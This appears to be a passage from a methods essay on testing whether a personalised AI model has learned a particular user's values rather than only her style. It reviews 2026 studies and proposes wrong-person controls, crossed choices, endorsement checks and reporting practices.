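Measuring more traits also makes it possible to correct for people or assistants that score high on everything. *EviDial* (2026) compared five ways of judging whether there was enough evidence to assess nine symptoms of depression. Subtracting each participant's average reduced the mean correlation between different symptoms from 0.31 to −0.07, but reduced the mean correlation for the same symptom across methods only from 0.74 to 0.62. *EviDial* cautions that these correlations alone don't confirm construct validity.

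A more serious problem is that the methods may share a source of error. In *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) had models play particular people while filling in a personality questionnaire, choosing what to do in various scenarios and answering open questions. Across three datasets, the scores met Campbell and Fiske's criteria in 63% to 75% of tests. But the same model gave all three sets of answers, so they could agree even if the model had misunderstood the person.

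The researchers also tested 75 public figures and fictional characters whose personality traits had been voted on by a website's users. When four models were given only dialogue, the traits in their behaviour correlated with the models' own questionnaire answers at 0.65 to 0.78, but with the users' votes at only 0.47 to 0.55. Part of the gap arises because the votes are a rough standard, but an evaluator of Ana's assistant still needs at least one measure that comes from Ana.

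Using a second model as judge may not help much. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, warns that shared data or model ancestry can make evidence look more independent than it is. If Ana's assistant and its judge both associate warmth with putting family first, their agreement will reflect that association rather than Ana's values. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) took two useful precautions: no judge rated models from its own provider, and the analysis included simple text counts, such as the number of disclaimers, which don't depend on a rater.

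### The strongest claim each result permits

Averaging the scores into one number can hide a failure on one of them. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) edited scientific claims and measured how often a judge's verdict stayed the same when the edit didn't matter, and how often it changed when the edit did. A judge that always gives the same verdict scores 1 and 0 on these measures, while one that changes its verdict after every edit scores 0 and 1. Both judges are useless, but both average 0.5. The seven real judges scored 0.945 on the first measure and only 0.319 on the second, so the average of 0.63 would hide the fact that they missed most of the edits that mattered.

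The evaluator of Ana's assistant should therefore keep five results separate:

- Gain: the assistant predicts Ana's answers better than a model with only her demographics.
- Record: when the assistant gets Ben's record, its predictions move towards Ben's answers.
- Crossed: in choices that set Ana's values against her style, it follows the value when she does.
- Endorsed: Ana cares about the reasons behind its advice, and more than she cares about the reasons in advice for a typical person.
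- Style: people who know Ana's writing think the assistant's messages sound like her.

| Gain | Record | Crossed | Endorsed | Style | Strongest claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Either | Either | No | Nothing specific to Ana |
| No | No | Either | Either | Yes | It writes like Ana |
| No | Yes | Either | Either | Either | It uses her record, but the record hasn't made its predictions better than demographics would |
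| Yes | No | Either | Either | Either | It beats the demographic baseline, but not because of anything individual in her record |
| Yes | Yes | No | Either | Either | It predicts her usual choices, possibly from her style |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Either | It predicts which priority she will act on, but not which one she wants to act on |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | It has learned the tested values but doesn't write like her |
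| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | It has learned the tested values and writes like her |

"No" means that the evaluator ran a test large enough to detect a useful effect and didn't find one. If the test was too small or nobody ran it, the result is unknown, and the evaluator can claim only what would be true whether the result was yes or no. For example, if Ana hasn't rated the reasons, the evaluator can say that the assistant predicts which priority she will act on, but should say nothing about what she wants.

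An assistant could get the result in the fourth row by giving typical answers, if the demographic baseline was a weak model that was bad at giving them. In that case, a stronger baseline would remove the gain.

The claims also cover only "the tested values". If every crossed choice set family against work, the results don't show whether the assistant knows how Ana weighs honesty against loyalty. Reynolds similarly argues that when studies are combined, each step from a test result to a broader claim needs its own evidence. A benchmark may correctly show that a model can infer the values of imaginary users, and a survey may correctly show that Ana likes her assistant, but together they don't show that the assistant inferred Ana's values.

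### A model that knows the values but not the style

Suppose Ana's assistant predicts her crossed choices and she endorses its reasons, but it writes like a bank.

This assistant would fail most style tests, but it could be the best of the candidates for advising Ana or screening job offers. To send messages in her name, it would need to write more like her, and a second model could rewrite its drafts. The evaluator should then check that the rewriting hasn't changed any decisions. Because different style measures barely correlate, asking Ana's friends is also better than relying on one low score.

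### Which tests to run first

The easiest check is to count the crossed choices in Ana's record. If there are none, her past choices can't separate her values from her style.

The next tests can use decisions the model hasn't seen, taken from the end of the record. One test is whether the model predicts these decisions more accurately than the average answers of other people do. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) made this comparison on four public datasets in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, and the average answer was more accurate than the language model in all four, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100.

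An evaluator who has predictions for many people can run a version of the wrong-person control by shuffling the predictions, without running the model again. The evaluator scores Ana's predictions against Ben's answers, Ben's against somebody else's, and so on. In one dataset, the original predictions explained 4.44% of the differences between people's answers to the same question. Across 10,000 shuffles, the figure was never above 0.036%. The predictions therefore contained a small amount of information about individuals.

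Giving the model another person's record takes more computing, but it can end an evaluation early. Romanova and colleagues tried this on five tasks from the LaMP benchmark. On four of them, including predicting product ratings and writing headlines, the right person's record was barely better than a random person's. They didn't build more closely matched records for those tasks because there was no advantage to explain.

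An assistant that fails these tests probably hasn't learned much about Ana's values, as long as the questions were about values and the tests were large enough. Passing shows only that tests that take more effort are worth running.

Crossed choices come next because they need Ana's time. Picking one short draft from each of 47 pairs might take her twenty minutes, but writing 47 good situations could take the evaluator days. Endorsement comes last because Ana has to rate advice and then rate some of it again weeks later.

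Style tests can run at any point, but they can't rule out value learning.

### How much data about one person is enough

Kinzinger and Hartmann note that the interviews behind Park and colleagues' digital twins came to about 6,500 words per person. Few people will provide that much about themselves for an email assistant.

The relevance of facts about a person seems to matter more than their number, as Zhang and Ma also found. In *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models increasing numbers of facts about people, and accuracy rose by less and less. On three survey tasks, the most informative fifth of the facts held about half of the predictive information. However, the researchers needed people's actual answers to identify the most useful facts, so these aren't known in advance.

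Adding more history can make results worse. *Less Is Personal* used a standard search to select items from users' histories and got the best results with five. With ten, average quality fell by 0.8 points on a scale of about 100, and the share of cases in which the history did more harm than good rose from 23.2% to 31.7%.

How the developer organises the data can matter too. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) sorted people's survey answers into background, ways of making decisions, and preferences. One small model predicted more accurately overall from this profile than from an unstructured one of the same length.

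Ahn and colleagues' results suggest why general information has limited value. They used people's repeated answers to the same questions to separate stable differences between people from noise. Most of the stable differences were specific to a question, such as liking jazz but not cilantro, rather than a general tendency to give high or low answers. People's earlier answers to the same question captured 58% of these question-specific differences, but the model captured only about 10%, even with a detailed profile.

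No fixed number of messages is enough. A dozen in which Ana turns something down and explains why may teach the assistant more about her values than a thousand jokes. The evaluator can check whether it has enough by giving it 10, 50 and then 200 messages and testing it on the same crossed choices each time. If its accuracy stays at 50%, more messages of the same kind probably won't help.

### When only an average is possible

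Each user in Romanova and colleagues' main experiment had about five test questions. A tenth of the users seemed to account for roughly half of the total effect of having the right record. But simulations in which every user benefited equally produced nearly the same pattern, so the researchers couldn't tell which users had really benefited.

Two hundred people with five crossed choices each would give 1,000 answers. If the assistants followed the person's value in 70% of them, that average would be fairly precise, but it wouldn't show whether Ana's assistant had learned her values. Every assistant might follow the value 70% of the time, or 140 of them might always follow it while the other 60 never do. A claim about Ana would need about as many crossed choices from her as a study of her alone.

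A claim about a group's answers is weaker still, because it can be true even if the model assigns the right mix of answers to the wrong people. Ahn and colleagues found 52 papers that applied simulated respondents to data. Of these, 35 tested only average answers, 11 also tested the spread of answers, and 6 compared predictions with each person's answers across several questions.

Group results can look better than individual ones. *Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations* (2026) compared simulated and real office routines on 13 measures, and the simulation looked more accurate on all 13 when the researchers averaged people together before comparing them. Wang and colleagues also found that better individual predictions sometimes came with a worse match to the group. Their group results stabilized at about 50 to 100 people, but adding people reduced only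 random variation, not the models' bias.

### What a report should disclose

*Evaluation Cards* (2026) collected 730 recommendations from 52 studies of benchmarks and found that they focused mainly on disclosure and much less on how to run a good test. Disclosure is useful, but it can't repair a weak design. A test without a wrong-person control can't show that a model learned about Ana in particular, even if the report describes the test openly.

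Bean and colleagues drew eight recommendations and a checklist from their review of benchmarks. The first recommendation is to define what the test measures. About 78% of the benchmark papers did, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. For Ana's assistant, the report should name the values tested and say whether the standard was her behaviour, her questionnaire answers or what she endorses on reflection. Bean and colleagues also recommend measuring each part of a complex quality separately, so the report should give style and values their own scores.

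They also recommend justifying the sample size, giving uncertainty estimates, checking whether the model saw the test questions in training, and analysing the errors. For example, if most of the assistant's mistakes occur when the work draft is jokey, style is probably influencing its predictions.

If the evaluation uses an LLM judge, a high reliability coefficient isn't enough, because the coefficient depends partly on which texts the judge rated (*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, 2026). The report should also say how often the judge wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects texts, measured against human labels, and whether its verdicts change when the instructions are reworded. It should say whether the judge rated each quality separately, as *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) did to avoid halo effects.

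The labels themselves may depend on surface features. Chen and colleagues trained simple models that looked only at the form of a text. When these models could compare two texts, they reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets. One dataset's creators tried to prevent a bias towards long answers, but the shorter answer was then correct in 59.7% of pairs. The report should include the score of a form-only model on the evaluator's own test.

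*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing the results for every question, so that other researchers can check what a score depends on. This is harder with personal records, because Ana's messages should stay private. With her permission, though, the evaluator could publish the invented situations, her choices and the model's predictions.

A verdict for Ana might then look like this, with invented numbers:

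> The assistant had 200 of Ana's messages. We tested it on 47 new situations in which family conflicted with work, the tone suggested the opposite choice, and Ana and Ben had chosen differently. It predicted Ana's choice in 36 (77%, 95% interval 63% to 86%). A model given only her demographics predicted 27. Given Ben's record, the assistant predicted Ben's choice in 34. Ana endorsed its reasons in 30 of the 36 situations it got right. Her friends didn't think its messages sounded like her. We did not test decisions about health, money or friends.
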